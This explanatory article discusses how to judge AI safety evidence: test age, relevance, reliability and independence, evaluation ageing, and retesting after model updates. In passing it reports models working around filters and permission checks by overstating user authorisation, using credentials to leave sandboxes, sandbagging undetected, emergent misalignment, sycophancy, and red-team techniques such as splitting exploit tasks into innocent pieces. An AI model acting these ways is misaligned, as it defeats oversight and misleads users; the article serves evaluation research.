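# How to judge evidence that an AI system is safe: age, relevance, reliability and independence

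## What is evidence of AI safety, and what does it mean to grade it?

Evidence of AI safety is anything a developer, an outside tester or a government offers to support the claim that an AI system will not cause a particular harm. It includes test scores, reports by experts who tried to break the system, records of its behaviour in use, and written arguments that tie these together. Developers publish much of it in system cards, which accompany new models and report how the company tested them and what protections are in place. Grading this evidence means judging how much to rely on each piece when making a decision, such as whether to release a system or let a hospital use it. People usually have to make such decisions without proof. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" in which AI systems improve quickly but evidence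 about their risks emerges slowly. A government that acts early may entrench measures that do not work, while one that waits for conclusive data may leave people exposed to harm.

A typical piece of evidence takes up a sentence or two. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the language model Claude Fable 5.1 reports that 10a Labs, a testing firm under contract to Anthropic, ran over 6,700 prompts against the model and could not get it to produce anything that an attacker could weaponise. How reassuring this is depends partly on how skilled the attackers were and how long they tried, but Anthropic gives no hours for 10a Labs. It also depends on what they attacked, which was the product with its filters on rather than the bare model, since the exercise was a test of the filters. Finally, it depends on whether people still use Fable 5.1. Anthropic announced the model's successor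 ten weeks later, in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

The same system card describes testing by another contractor, Trajectory Labs, which sent a similar number of requests, over 6,500, in about 74 hours. Its testers also failed to get a complete working exploit (a program that takes advantage of a security flaw) out of Fable 5.1 alone. But they split some of the tasks into innocent-looking pieces for Fable 5.1 to do, and in four sessions they got a working exploit after a second, weaker model supplied the critical steps. Anthropic expects that weaker models would do about as well unaided. Whether these results count against Fable 5.1 depends on the exact claim being made about it.

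### The parts of a safety claim

A safety claim is a statement that a named system, used in a stated way, will not cause a stated harm above a stated level during a stated period. If any of these parts is missing, two people can agree on every test result and still disagree about whether the system is safe. "Fable 5.1 is safe against cyber misuse" lacks nearly all of them. A usable version might be "Until Anthropic next changes the model or its filters, at most one in a thousand serious attempts to misuse Fable 5.1, open to the general public with its release-day filters, will give the attacker a working exploit that weaker models could not have produced." The wording and threshold are invented, but they show how to interpret the Trajectory Labs result. It counts against this claim if weaker models could not have done the same, and is otherwise irrelevant.

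Published claims often fall short of this. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett and colleagues, 2026) describes a review that took about four person-months. The reviewers examined a document in which Google DeepMind argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the ability to cause severe harm by scheming, meaning covertly pursuing aims its developer did not intend. They praised the document's clarity but found no definition of "severe harm" and had to supply their own: losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident. They could not tell whether the system was the language model alone or the model with its tools and memory. The stated use was "internal deployment", which might mean use by one research group or by the whole of Google, with some 185,000 employees. The reviewers also wanted to know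 what observations would mark the end of the period in which the argument was valid, because a developer has commercial reasons to build several of the abilities whose absence the argument relied on.

The threshold is the easiest part to set after the results are in. Srivastava (2026) proposes *R-BED*, a procedure for turning test results into deployment decisions, in which evaluators set the highest tolerable failure rate before they test. If the evidence is too limited to support or reject a claim, the claim is labelled "unresolved", which Srivastava notes does not mean safe.

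### The model and the configured system

People always use a model as part of a configured system, which also includes its prompts, tools, permissions, data, safeguards and setting of use, even though they speak of testing "the model". Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, the learned numbers that make up the model itself. But Mythos 5.1 has looser safeguards, and Anthropic gives direct access to it only to people and organisations it has vetted. The same is true of the 5.2 versions. A Fable user may also be dealing with more than one model. When the filters of Fable 5.2 block a request about cybersecurity or biology, a different Claude model answers instead, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

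Small changes in configuration can change a test result substantially. Anthropic put harmful requests in seven languages to Fable 5.1 through its bare programming interface and through the chat site claude.ai, where a system prompt (standing instructions from the company) precedes every conversation. Anthropic counted 94.67% of the responses as harmless on the bare interface and 99.53% on claude.ai. That is about one failure in 19 responses compared with about one in 210, from the same model weights. Neither figure describes the full product, because Anthropic left its real-time filters out of both runs. For a business that builds its own service on the interface without any such instructions, 94.67% is a much better estimate.

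### Kinds of evidence

An evaluation is a planned test of what a model or system can do, tends to do, or can be made to do. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University distinguishes evaluations of a model's outputs alone from evaluations of the effects on people and connected systems. Nearly all evaluations measure proxies, because evaluators can't cause a real harm, such as a biological attack, to find out whether a chatbot would have helped with it.

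A capability test measures what a model can do. For example, Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1 a set of 50 kinds of crash in the browser Firefox 147 and had it write exploits for them. It succeeded in 245 of 250 trials, compared with 221 for the earlier Mythos 5, but the test left out the sandbox that protects real Firefox users. Scores depend on elicitation, which is testers' effort to bring out the most a model can do through prompting, tools, computing time or extra training. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) gives an older example. GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of a class of memory flaws on one benchmark. When other researchers put better supporting software around the same model, it exploited 71% in a single attempt and 100% with several.

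Tests of behavioural tendencies examine what a model *will* do, as distinct from what it can do. Anthropic put Mythos 5.2 through more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox (a closed-off computing environment), and most of them could be solved only by breaking out. Help Net Security reports that Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of the scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. Compared with earlier Claude models, Mythos 5.2 also more often voiced a suspicion that it was being tested, so it is hard to know how much of the improvement would carry over to ordinary work.

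Safeguard tests examine the measures meant to prevent or limit harm, such as refusal training and filters. Testers mostly use red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a system fail or misbehave to find its weaknesses. The 10a Labs exercise was one example. In another, the security firm Gray Swan used an automated attacker to try to get Fable 5.1 to answer 100 harmful questions and 100 "dual-use" ones, whose answers could serve good or bad ends. The attacker got useful information on two questions, both dual-use.

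Trials with people give evidence closer to real-world consequences. CSET describes an uplift study as one that compares how people do at a task with and without access to a model. The Fable 5.1 system card reports a similar but less controlled trial. Five teams, each pairing a biologist with a specialist in language models, had 16 hours to plan a defence against a hypothetical engineered crop disease. The graders could not reliably tell the work of plant-disease specialists from that of general microbiologists, and seven of nine participants thought the task impossible without the model. That last figure reports opinion and doesn't measure the model's effect, because every team had the model and there was no comparison group. People also differ a great deal. CSET cites a trial on planning biological attacks in which the participants' own expertise mattered more than access to a language model.

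Monitoring after release draws on real use. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for its model GPT-6 Astra describes automated checks for misbehaviour on all outside use in which the model operates tools. Anthropic monitored use inside the company and found that in fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs, Mythos 5.1 worked around filters or permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. No laboratory test is as realistic, but monitoring of the public product starts only once the public is exposed, and its counts include only what the monitor catches.

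A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use. British regulators formally introduced the practice for the nuclear industry in 1965 (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026), and the aerospace and car industries use it too. The DeepMind document that Barrett and colleagues reviewed is a safety case. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) distinguishes claims that assert safety directly, claims that hold only under stated constraints, and claims that rest on the system's capabilities. DeepMind made an inability claim, meaning that the system is safe because it lacks the capability needed to cause the harm. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is built similarly. Its argument about misaligned models makes eight numbered claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong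 covert capabilities, and it lists as a limitation that this claim might be wrong.

A safety case shows which result is supposed to support which claim, so that other people can find weak steps in the argument, but it adds no new observations. Feakins and colleagues think AI developers use the term but have dropped much of the method. Engineers consider an aircraft safe because of decisions they made throughout its development, and test flights are only one step in that process. AI safety cases, in contrast, tend to argue that the developer looked for problems at release and found none. If Feakins and colleagues are right, the typical AI safety case relies heavily on tests that found no problems, so its strength depends largely on how much those results count as evidence of safety.

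### How much a result should count

A result supports a claim to the extent that one would have been less likely to see it if the claim were false. The likelihood ratio puts a number on this:

likelihood ratio = probability of the result if the claim is true ÷ probability of the result if the claim is false

A reader multiplies the ratio by the odds they gave the claim before seeing the result. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged.

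Suppose, with invented numbers, that a red team reports finding no practical way past a system's filters, and a reader wants to judge the claim that none exists. If the claim is true, the team will report this 95% of the time and raise a false alarm the other 5%. If the claim is false, the team will still miss the hole half the time. The report is therefore 0.95 ÷ 0.50 = 1.9 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. A reader who began at even odds now has odds of 1.9 to 1, a probability of about 66%. If the team missed a hole only 5% of the time, the same sentence in the system card would give a ratio of 19 and a probability of 95%. If the team missed a hole 90% of the time, that sentence would give a ratio barely above 1 and a probability of 51%.

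Barrett and colleagues applied this reasoning to DeepMind's tests. The results gave moderate support to the narrow claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not reliably show the worrying abilities on the tasks DeepMind had designed, but only weak support to the claim that it lacked them in deployment. They described the support in words rather than figures because the probabilities would have been highly subjective and the tests overlapped. The two reviewers who weighed the evidence found that the exercise helped their own thinking but that its outputs were not directly useful, and the same is probably true of this kind of arithmetic in general.

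The arithmetic does explain why good and bad results differ in weight. If the red team finds a way through and someone else repeats it, the ratio is zero, because that could not happen if the claim were true. No number of clean tests on the same system can then rescue the claim. A clean test is less decisive. Barnett and Thiergart argue that testers who succeed in eliciting an ability establish a lower bound on what a model can do, but testers who fail establish no upper bound, because better elicitation might always turn up more. Clean results still carry some weight. If a team that finds nineteen holes in twenty finds none, that is considerable evidence for the claim. Barnett and Thiergart also allow that for misuse by people, the testers need only search better than the attackers would, which is possible in principle, if very hard in practice. They consider a misaligned system acting by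 itself a harder case, because it might use abilities that no tester managed to elicit.

"We have found no evidence of X" is partly a statement about the search for X. OpenAI states that it has not seen evidence of GPT-6 Astra hiding reasoning inside ordinary-looking text. Just before that, it reports that when its researchers pushed the model to evade monitoring, the model could sandbag, or deliberately underperform on tests, without detection. This raises the question of how likely OpenAI was to notice hidden reasoning if there had been any.

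A positive finding proves that a behaviour is possible in the configuration tested, but not how common it is or whether it would matter outside the test. Still, the asymmetry between positive and negative findings has already changed what developers claim. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies released models with additional safeguards because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices to develop biological weapons. These companies can no longer argue that the model cannot help, so they need a different kind of evidence, which shows that the safeguards will hold.

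### Four questions to put to a result

Four properties of a result affect the likelihood ratio: age, relevance, reliability and independence. Age covers how old the result is and what has changed since. Relevance is whether the thing tested matches the system and the use in the claim. Reliability is whether the method would have found the problem if there was one. Independence depends on who produced the result and what they stood to gain from it. An outdated test, a test of a different system, an insensitive method and a tester who would prefer to find nothing all make a clean result more probable even if the claim is false.

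A result can do well on one question and badly on another. If a clinic had built an advice service on the bare interface of Fable 5.1 the day after release, the 99.53% figure would have been recent but would have come from a different system. If a university group with no ties to Anthropic tried twenty well-known jailbreaks (tricks for getting past safeguards) from the internet and reported that none worked, its result would be independent but nearly worthless, because any developer blocks those tricks first. In Srivastava's scheme too, independence qualifies evidence but does not make it correct.

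These four questions are one useful way to grade evidence, but the field has no single accepted scheme. *AgentStripes* (2026) gives numerical credits to evidence about AI agents, while *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) sorts evidence by how directly it bears on the kind of system in question. Srivastava refuses to compute any overall score and says that nobody has yet validated *R-BED* in practice. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a format for reporting test results, warns that a complete record may describe a poor test. Zvi Mowshowitz, one of the more persistent readers of system cards, considers the final judgement at the leading companies still largely informal. "A bunch of data is gathered, and then we vibe," he writes of Anthropic's risk assessments in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), though he adds that most of the time the decisions come out well.

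## How quickly does a safety evaluation go out of date?

Evidence about an AI system can lose value even if the system doesn't change. A test result records what happened on one day, but people use it to predict what will happen when the system is in use. That also depends on the users' skill, tools and money, which keep changing. A hacking test that finds no problem can go out of date within months, because people keep finding ways to make the same model more capable. Proof that a system has a weakness, however, stays relevant for about as long as the system exists.

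### Three ages of one result

A result's age can be counted from three dates: when the test was designed, when it was run, and when the model was released. The publication date may match none of them. For example, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, June 2026) reported on models that included Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025. One of its tests, the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, dates from 2024. A reader who relied on the publication date would underestimate the age of both the model and the test by more than a year.

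The test, the run and the model can each be old, and each causes a different problem. If the test is old, its questions may have leaked or become too easy. If the run is old, testers and attackers may have learned better techniques since. If the model is old, the result may be sound, but we may learn little from it about the models most people now use. Rerunning an old test on an old model updates only the run.

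Researchers often don't report when they tested a model. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) examined 18,574 papers that tested language models in fields such as medicine and law. Of the papers whose full text could be extracted, only 18.4% gave the date of testing. Where the date was missing, the study generally assumed that testing took place six months before publication. On that basis, the median paper's best model was 10.45 points behind the best one available at the time, on a capability index from the research group Epoch AI. For comparison, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5 are 7.9 points apart. Among papers that did give a date, the median gap was 3.52 points, so either the assumption exaggerates the lag or the more careful researchers also choose better models. About half of the abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" in general, which hides the age of the model.

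### How a result ages when the system stays the same

The best-documented cause of safety evaluations going out of date is computing time. An agent is a model that works through a task by itself using tools. It reads and writes text in small units called tokens, and testers limit how many it may use, mainly to save money. An agent that hits the limit fails the task, even if it was close to succeeding.

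The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, worked with the security firm Irregular to test how raising the token limit affects the performance of models released up to November 2025. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that about 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. A later AISI analysis, *More compute, more capability*, estimates the length of cyber task that a model can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. For one recent model, this rose from about 40 minutes at 2.5 million tokens to about 4 hours at 50 million.

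Almost anyone can afford a budget of 50 million tokens. AISI's runs at that limit cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. As token prices fall, a person with a fixed amount of money can get more out of an unchanged model. AISI found that each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by about the same amount. In its example, a model that succeeds 5% of the time at 2 million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million, or about 5.4 percentage points per doubling. If token prices halved every year (an invented rate), an attacker with a fixed amount of money would gain about 5.4 points a year from the same model.

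Results in other subjects may age more slowly. When McFadyen and colleagues raised the limits from their usual published levels, scores rose by an average of 11.9 percentage points on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, and 11.7 on FrontierMath, though they used only 12 FrontierMath problems. The average gain was only 0.3 points on HealthBench, a medical test, and on SWE-Bench Pro, a programming test whose usual limit was already generous. The models could submit up to 999 answers per attempt and needed only one to be right. In half of the runs, they also learned whether each answer was right. Attackers often have this kind of feedback, since an exploit either works or it doesn't, but patients asking for medical advice do not.

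The same researchers give a simple way to check whether a score was still rising when the test stopped:

slope at the limit = (score at the limit − score at half the limit) ÷ log₁₀ 2

A model's score is treated as roughly flat if it rises by less than 1 percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens. A model that scores 57% with half the token budget and 60% with all of it is gaining about 10 points per tenfold increase (3 ÷ log₁₀ 2), so 60% is probably well short of what it can do. All ten models that took AISI's short cyber tasks were still improving at 50 million tokens, while all six on HealthBench had levelled off within the usual limit. A flat curve suggests that a larger budget wouldn't raise the score much, but different software around the model could still raise it.

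The software around a model can greatly affect its score. In November 2026 OpenAI's model GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup of the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 and 100% on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models. (Zvi Mowshowitz quotes both figures from ARC Prize, which runs the test, in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.) If nobody had built the adapted setup until a year later, people would have underestimated the model by about 30 points for that year. Barnett and Thiergart describe a much larger jump for GPT-4 Turbo, from 5% to 71%, but it dates from 2024. They thought later models might depend less on such software, so that jump is a poor guide to the gains available now.

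These experiments held the model fixed and varied its budget or setup, and none repeated an old test after a wait. They show how far a score could move, but not how quickly real users would catch up.

Safeguards age as attackers invent new methods, but the public evidence for this is weaker. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59% of the requests in a set of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 91.5% for its successor, GPT-6 Astra. This comparison doesn't show whether Sol resisted more of the attacks known at its own release, which would be evidence of ageing. There is better evidence that a short test is worth little. In December 2025, the UK's technology ministry (DSIT) announced in *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* that every system the institute had tested was vulnerable to some form of bypass. The time its experts needed to find a universal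 jailbreak, a general way round a model's safety rules, had risen from minutes to several hours between model generations. A red team that stopped after one hour could therefore have missed the jailbreak and passed the newer model.

OpenAI also checks new models against jailbreaks from its earlier rounds of testing. This is a sensible way to keep old vulnerabilities from returning, but it gives no information about attacks that nobody has thought of yet.

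New users can also make a result out of date. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organisations on the first day and to all paying ChatGPT users over the following days. Misuse records from the first day would have been a poor guide to misuse in the second week, even though the model was the same. Theft of the model's weights is a more extreme case. Barnett and Thiergart point out that testers can hope to outdo attackers partly because they may have things attackers lack, such as a version of the model without safety training. If someone steals the weights, testers mostly lose that advantage, and a misuse test that found no problems loses much of its value.

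### Leaked and saturated tests

Developers train models on huge amounts of text, which can include test questions. A model trained on the answers may score well without having the skill being tested. Gringras and Salahshoor cite Balloccu and colleagues (2024), who audited 255 studies and found that researchers had exposed about 4.7 million test items to ChatGPT's models in roughly a year.

A leak of test questions doesn't affect the scores of models that had already finished training, unless they could search the web during the test. It does make the test unreliable for later models. Leaked hacking problems make a model look more dangerous than it is, while leaked harmful requests make it look safer, because a developer can train it to refuse those exact requests while it still answers similar ones.

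A test is saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that it no longer separates them. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of hacking ability. But *GPT-6 Astra*, a commentary by the Italian technology company noze, reports that the model scored only 39.0% on a version rebuilt from vulnerabilities of the previous three months. The newer vulnerabilities may be harder, or Astra's training data may have included descriptions of the older ones. Either way, the 100% score does not show that Astra can exploit every vulnerability.

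Saturation is a bigger problem for someone trying to show that a model lacks an ability. The longest task in AISI's set of short cyber tasks would take a person 12 hours, and AISI reports that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 succeeded nearly every time on the longest tasks. We therefore can't use the set to determine whether these models would fail at 15-hour tasks or at 100-hour tasks.

### What "current models" cannot do

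Claims about the limits of current models go out of date especially fast, because new models replace the current ones within months. In December 2025 the British government announced that a model had completed an expert-level cyber task for the first time. By April 2026 Mythos Preview was succeeding at 73% of such tasks, according to AISI.

AISI's simulated company networks also went out of date quickly as tests. In April 2026 Mythos Preview took over a network called The Last Ones, which requires a 32-step attack that AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI then spent five months building a much harder network, Zero Energy, with no deliberately planted way in. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI predicted no model released in 2026 would get through. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, at a median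 cost of $168, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The conditions favoured the attacker. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) notes that AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, that no security team was defending the network, and that a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended.

These results show differences between models, with no change in any one model over time. GPT-5.6 Sol did not get better or worse at hacking when its successors arrived, so its failures are still decent evidence about Sol under the conditions AISI used. Only the broader claim that AI models can't break into a network like this is out of date. The same goes for ARC-AGI-3. Leading models scored under 1% when the ARC Prize Foundation launched the test in March 2026, and the 70.3% on the standard setup in November came from a newer model.

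Estimates of the speed of progress also go out of date. The British government's announcement put the doubling time for the length of some cyber tasks at about eight months. AISI later estimated 4.7 months, using a fixed limit of 2.5 million tokens. When it raised the limit to 50 million, the trend for models released over the past year became about 60% steeper.

A reader can avoid much of this by replacing "current models" with the names of the models and the date. Bengio and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that agents "can now" reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. Read as a claim about the agents available at the start of 2026, that statement does not go out of date.

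### Alert thresholds and the next scheduled test

Some developers let a result for one model cover the models that follow it. Google DeepMind sets alert thresholds below the level at which it considers an ability dangerous. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* describes how this works for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If a model stays below the alert threshold, DeepMind assumes that any model it develops before the next regular test will stay below the dangerous level.

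For this to be safe, the gap between the two levels has to be large enough:

dangerous level − alert threshold > improvement before the next test + ability the last test missed

Suppose, with invented thresholds, that a developer considers a model dangerous once it can complete cyber tasks that take a person 16 hours, and sets the alert at 4 hours. Task length has to double twice to get from the alert threshold to the danger threshold. If it doubles every eight months, a developer whose model tests just under the alert threshold has about 16 months before models reach the danger threshold. That falls to a little over nine months if task length doubles every 4.7 months.

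But this assumes that the test measured the model's full ability. For one of AISI's models, a larger token budget raised the estimated length of task it could complete from 40 minutes to 4 hours, a factor of six. A model that scored just under 4 hours with the smaller budget could therefore be capable of tasks of nearly 24 hours. It would already have been past the dangerous level when it passed the test, and testing more often with the same small budget would not have helped.

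Barnett and Thiergart object that the dangerous ability may arrive at the same time as its supposed warning sign, in which case no buffer would be wide enough.

There is still a reasonable case for alert thresholds, because a developer produces many versions of a model and can't run every expensive test on each one. A low threshold with frequent, well-funded tests may work for abilities that grow slowly and steadily, but hacking ability has not been growing like that. OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 Sol below "Critical", the top level on its scale of cyber risk, but could not rule out that level for Astra after testing it, so Sol's rating would have been a bad substitute for those tests.

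### When should a result expire?

The simplest rule is to give each evaluation a fixed expiry date. Anyone can check whether the date has passed, and nobody has to track new developments. But if someone publishes a new jailbreak before that date, the evaluation may be out of date before it expires.

The alternative is to treat a result as out of date once certain events happen. After the Zero Energy results, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre advised organisations to consider any cyber-risk analysis from 2025 or earlier outdated, Engadget reports. This approach ties expiry to the events that actually make results outdated, but somebody has to watch for them. A developer has little incentive to look hard for an event that would invalidate its own favourable result, and attackers may keep a new method secret.

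It makes sense for a result to lapse on a set date, or sooner if a listed event occurs. For a red-team test that found no problems in a chatbot that hasn't changed since, the limit might be six months, though that number is a guess. The result could lapse sooner if someone publishes an attack that works on a similar model, if the weights leak, if the developer opens the product to a new group of users, or if the cost of a long run falls by half. The limit could reasonably be longer for a medical score that levelled off at a small token budget, and it should be shorter for a hacking score that was still rising when the tokens ran out.

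Evidence of a weakness doesn't need an early expiry date. If a jailbreak worked on a system in March and nobody has changed the system since, it will almost certainly work in December. Evidence of an ability also lasts, because better techniques can only add to what a model has already been shown to do. However, the harm that ability can cause may shrink as defences improve. The computers in Zero Energy lacked security updates from September 2026 onward, so some of the attacks that worked there may already fail on a fully updated network, although the models would be just as able to look for new ones.

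## When does an update to the system invalidate earlier results?

Developers usually keep changing an AI system soon after testing it. They retrain the model, reword its instructions, connect new tools and look for cheaper ways to run it. An update invalidates an earlier test result if it changes something the result depended on, but people often misjudge what a result depended on. For example, training a model even on harmless data can make it comply with harmful requests more often.

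### What can change after a test

| What changes | How it can affect safety |
|---|---|
| Weights | Further training can alter any behaviour, including behaviour the developer did not mean to touch. |
| System prompt | The same weights can respond differently under different instructions, as Fable 5.1 did on claude.ai and on the bare interface. |
| Tools and permissions | The model may make no more mistakes than before, but each one can do more damage. A wrong refund matters more if the model can send the money itself. |
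| Memory | Notes from past conversations affect later ones, so a long-standing user may see behaviour that a tester with an empty memory does not. |
| Retrieval sources | New documents may contain errors, or instructions that an attacker has planted for the model to follow. |
| Filters | A looser filter lets through answers that the old one blocked. |
| Compression | Storing the model's numbers less precisely saves money but can weaken refusals. |
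| Hosting service | The provider can change most of the above and keep the same model name. |

Updates can make unfavorable results out of date too. If a red team got past a filter in March and the developer replaced the filter in April, the March result no longer shows that the system is vulnerable. Someone has to try the same attack on the new filter to find out whether it still works.

### Further training

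Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples, usually to suit it to a particular job. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, tested whether fine-tuning weakens a model's refusals even when the examples are harmless. They trained OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat on Alpaca, a public set of general-purpose instructions and answers. Before and after this training, they gave each model 330 harmful instructions and had GPT-4 score the responses from 1 to 5. The share of responses with the worst score rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama. Another harmless dataset, Dolly, had a similar but smaller effect.

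Later work partly confirmed this. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, fine-tuned two small open models on the same two datasets. Both became substantially more harmful every time, but the size of the increase varied. In the most extreme case, a model's harmfulness score was 0.73 or 0.82 depending only on the random seed, the number that fixes the chance elements of training. The increase was much smaller when they trained a model on its own answers to the same questions, which suggests that the new content causes most of the harm.

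A year later, much of the same team got more mixed results in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026). They fine-tuned four small models and asked them 1,840 unsafe questions. Safety generally got worse during the first two passes through the training data and then recovered. By the end, the two largest models were about as safe as before fine-tuning, and one of the smaller ones was safer. Some of the apparent damage was a grading error. Models trained on multiple-choice questions answered the unsafe questions with a single letter, and the automated grader marked many of these answers as unsafe.

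These models are all small or old, so the exact figures are a poor guide to the leading models of late 2026. Still, checking that the training data is harmless doesn't show that a fine-tuned model is safe. The developer has to test the model again, and should read some of its answers as well as the score.

Narrow training on bad examples can have much broader effects. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code, and its answers to unrelated questions began to express a willingness to harm people and a wish to take over the world. They called this emergent misalignment. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that the rate of misaligned answers depended heavily on the questions. It was 20% on eight questions Betley and colleagues had selected afterwards for interesting behaviour, but 6% on 48 questions they had registered in advance.

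Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced emergent misalignment in GPT-4o and then looked for it in 12 open models. They trained each model once on insecure code and once on secure code, to separate it from the ordinary damage of fine-tuning. Only two of the 12 showed it consistently, and both had more than 200 billion parameters. It appeared late in training. In five of the seven runs where it occurred, they could have avoided it by stopping early, after the model had learned at least 90% of the task.

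Researchers still disagree about how robust the effect is. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports misaligned answers to between 26.8% and 34.5% of unrelated prompts after narrow training on medicine, finance or sport. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reproduces the effect but finds it very sensitive to minor features of the training data. Answer length largely explained why a few good examples seemed to cure the misalignment almost at once. Until this is settled, anyone who fine-tunes a large model for one job should also retest behaviour unrelated to that job.

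### Compression and hosting

People who use a model through an outside service may not know that it has changed. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) distinguishes version drift, in which the provider keeps the same model but changes the infrastructure, safety filters or default settings, from product drift, in which the provider replaces or removes the model behind the name. In both cases, auditors still use the same model name, and nothing in the response reveals the change.

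Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a statistical test for such changes. An auditor collects about ten answers to each of 20 to 25 prompts from the service, and as many from a trusted copy of the model. The auditor then compares the answers position by position and counts how often the characters match:

difference = average match within the trusted set + average match within the service's set − 2 × average match between the sets

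If the service runs the same model, answers from different sets should be about as similar as answers from the same set, so the difference between these two levels of similarity should be near zero. To find out how large a difference could arise by chance, the auditor repeatedly draws both sets from the trusted copy.

In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues used this method to check 31 endpoints (points of access to a particular model at a particular provider) that offered Meta's Llama models. Eleven produced output that differed from that of Meta's published weights. On one task, the output of Perplexity's Llama-3 8B differed from the original's about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo's did. Each check cost less than $1. But the method measures differences in text, so a flagged endpoint could be just as safe as the original. It also misses some changes, with a median detection rate of 77.4% in simulations.

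Providers also make changes. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) reports 37 suspected changes found by checking 189 endpoints hourly for more than four months. When the researchers asked some of the providers about earlier suspected changes, Lambda and Nebius AI replied that they could not share details. Nebius AI added that it makes changes regularly.

One common change is compression, also called quantization, which stores a model's numbers with fewer bits. In *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026), researchers compressed the working cache (the stored record of the text so far) of 11 models by different amounts. Safety collapsed at 6 bits in some models and only at 2 bits in others, so no single threshold was safe for all of them. A standard measure of how well a model predicts text did not detect the collapse. *Quantization Undoes Alignment* (2026) reports that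 with 3-bit compression, models gave biased answers on 6–21% of the test items where they had shown no bias before. Compression isn't always harmful, though. *Silent Alarm* (2026) notes that it sometimes makes a model refuse more.

A hospital that picks an open model because of its published refusal scores should therefore run its own refusal test through the service it will use.

### The GPT-4o sycophancy update

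In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because the model had become sycophantic, telling users what they wanted to hear. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change rewarded the model in training for responses like those users had given a thumbs-up. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

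OpenAI's automated tests of the update, including tests of behaviour, generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a release mostly concerned harm by malicious users. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had not asked them to look for sycophancy and had no release test for it. OpenAI released the update because users had responded well.

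OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes widespread reports that the model praised almost any idea and supported delusions. By Sunday OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt as a quick fix. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

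Rerunning every existing release test would not have stopped this update, because none of them measured sycophancy. If the combination of changes caused the problem, testing each change separately would also have missed it. Experts noticed a possible problem during open-ended use, but OpenAI gave their impressions less weight than the quantitative results. OpenAI later said it would add sycophancy tests and let behavioural problems block a release, even if the evidence was only qualitative.

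### Matching the retest to the change

If a developer reran every test after every change, updates would be very slow. Srivastava proposes a more selective approach as part of *R-BED*. The developer keeps a register with an entry for each piece of evidence. The entry "pins" the configured system, recording exactly how each part stood at the time of the test. It also declares which parts the result depends on, and whether each is critical, relevant or peripheral to it. When a part changes, the developer classes the change as a patch, minor or major, and looks up what to do:

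| Dependence on the changed part | Patch | Minor change | Major change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | Review | Retest | Invalid |
| Relevant | No effect | Review | Retest |
| Peripheral | No effect | No effect | Review |

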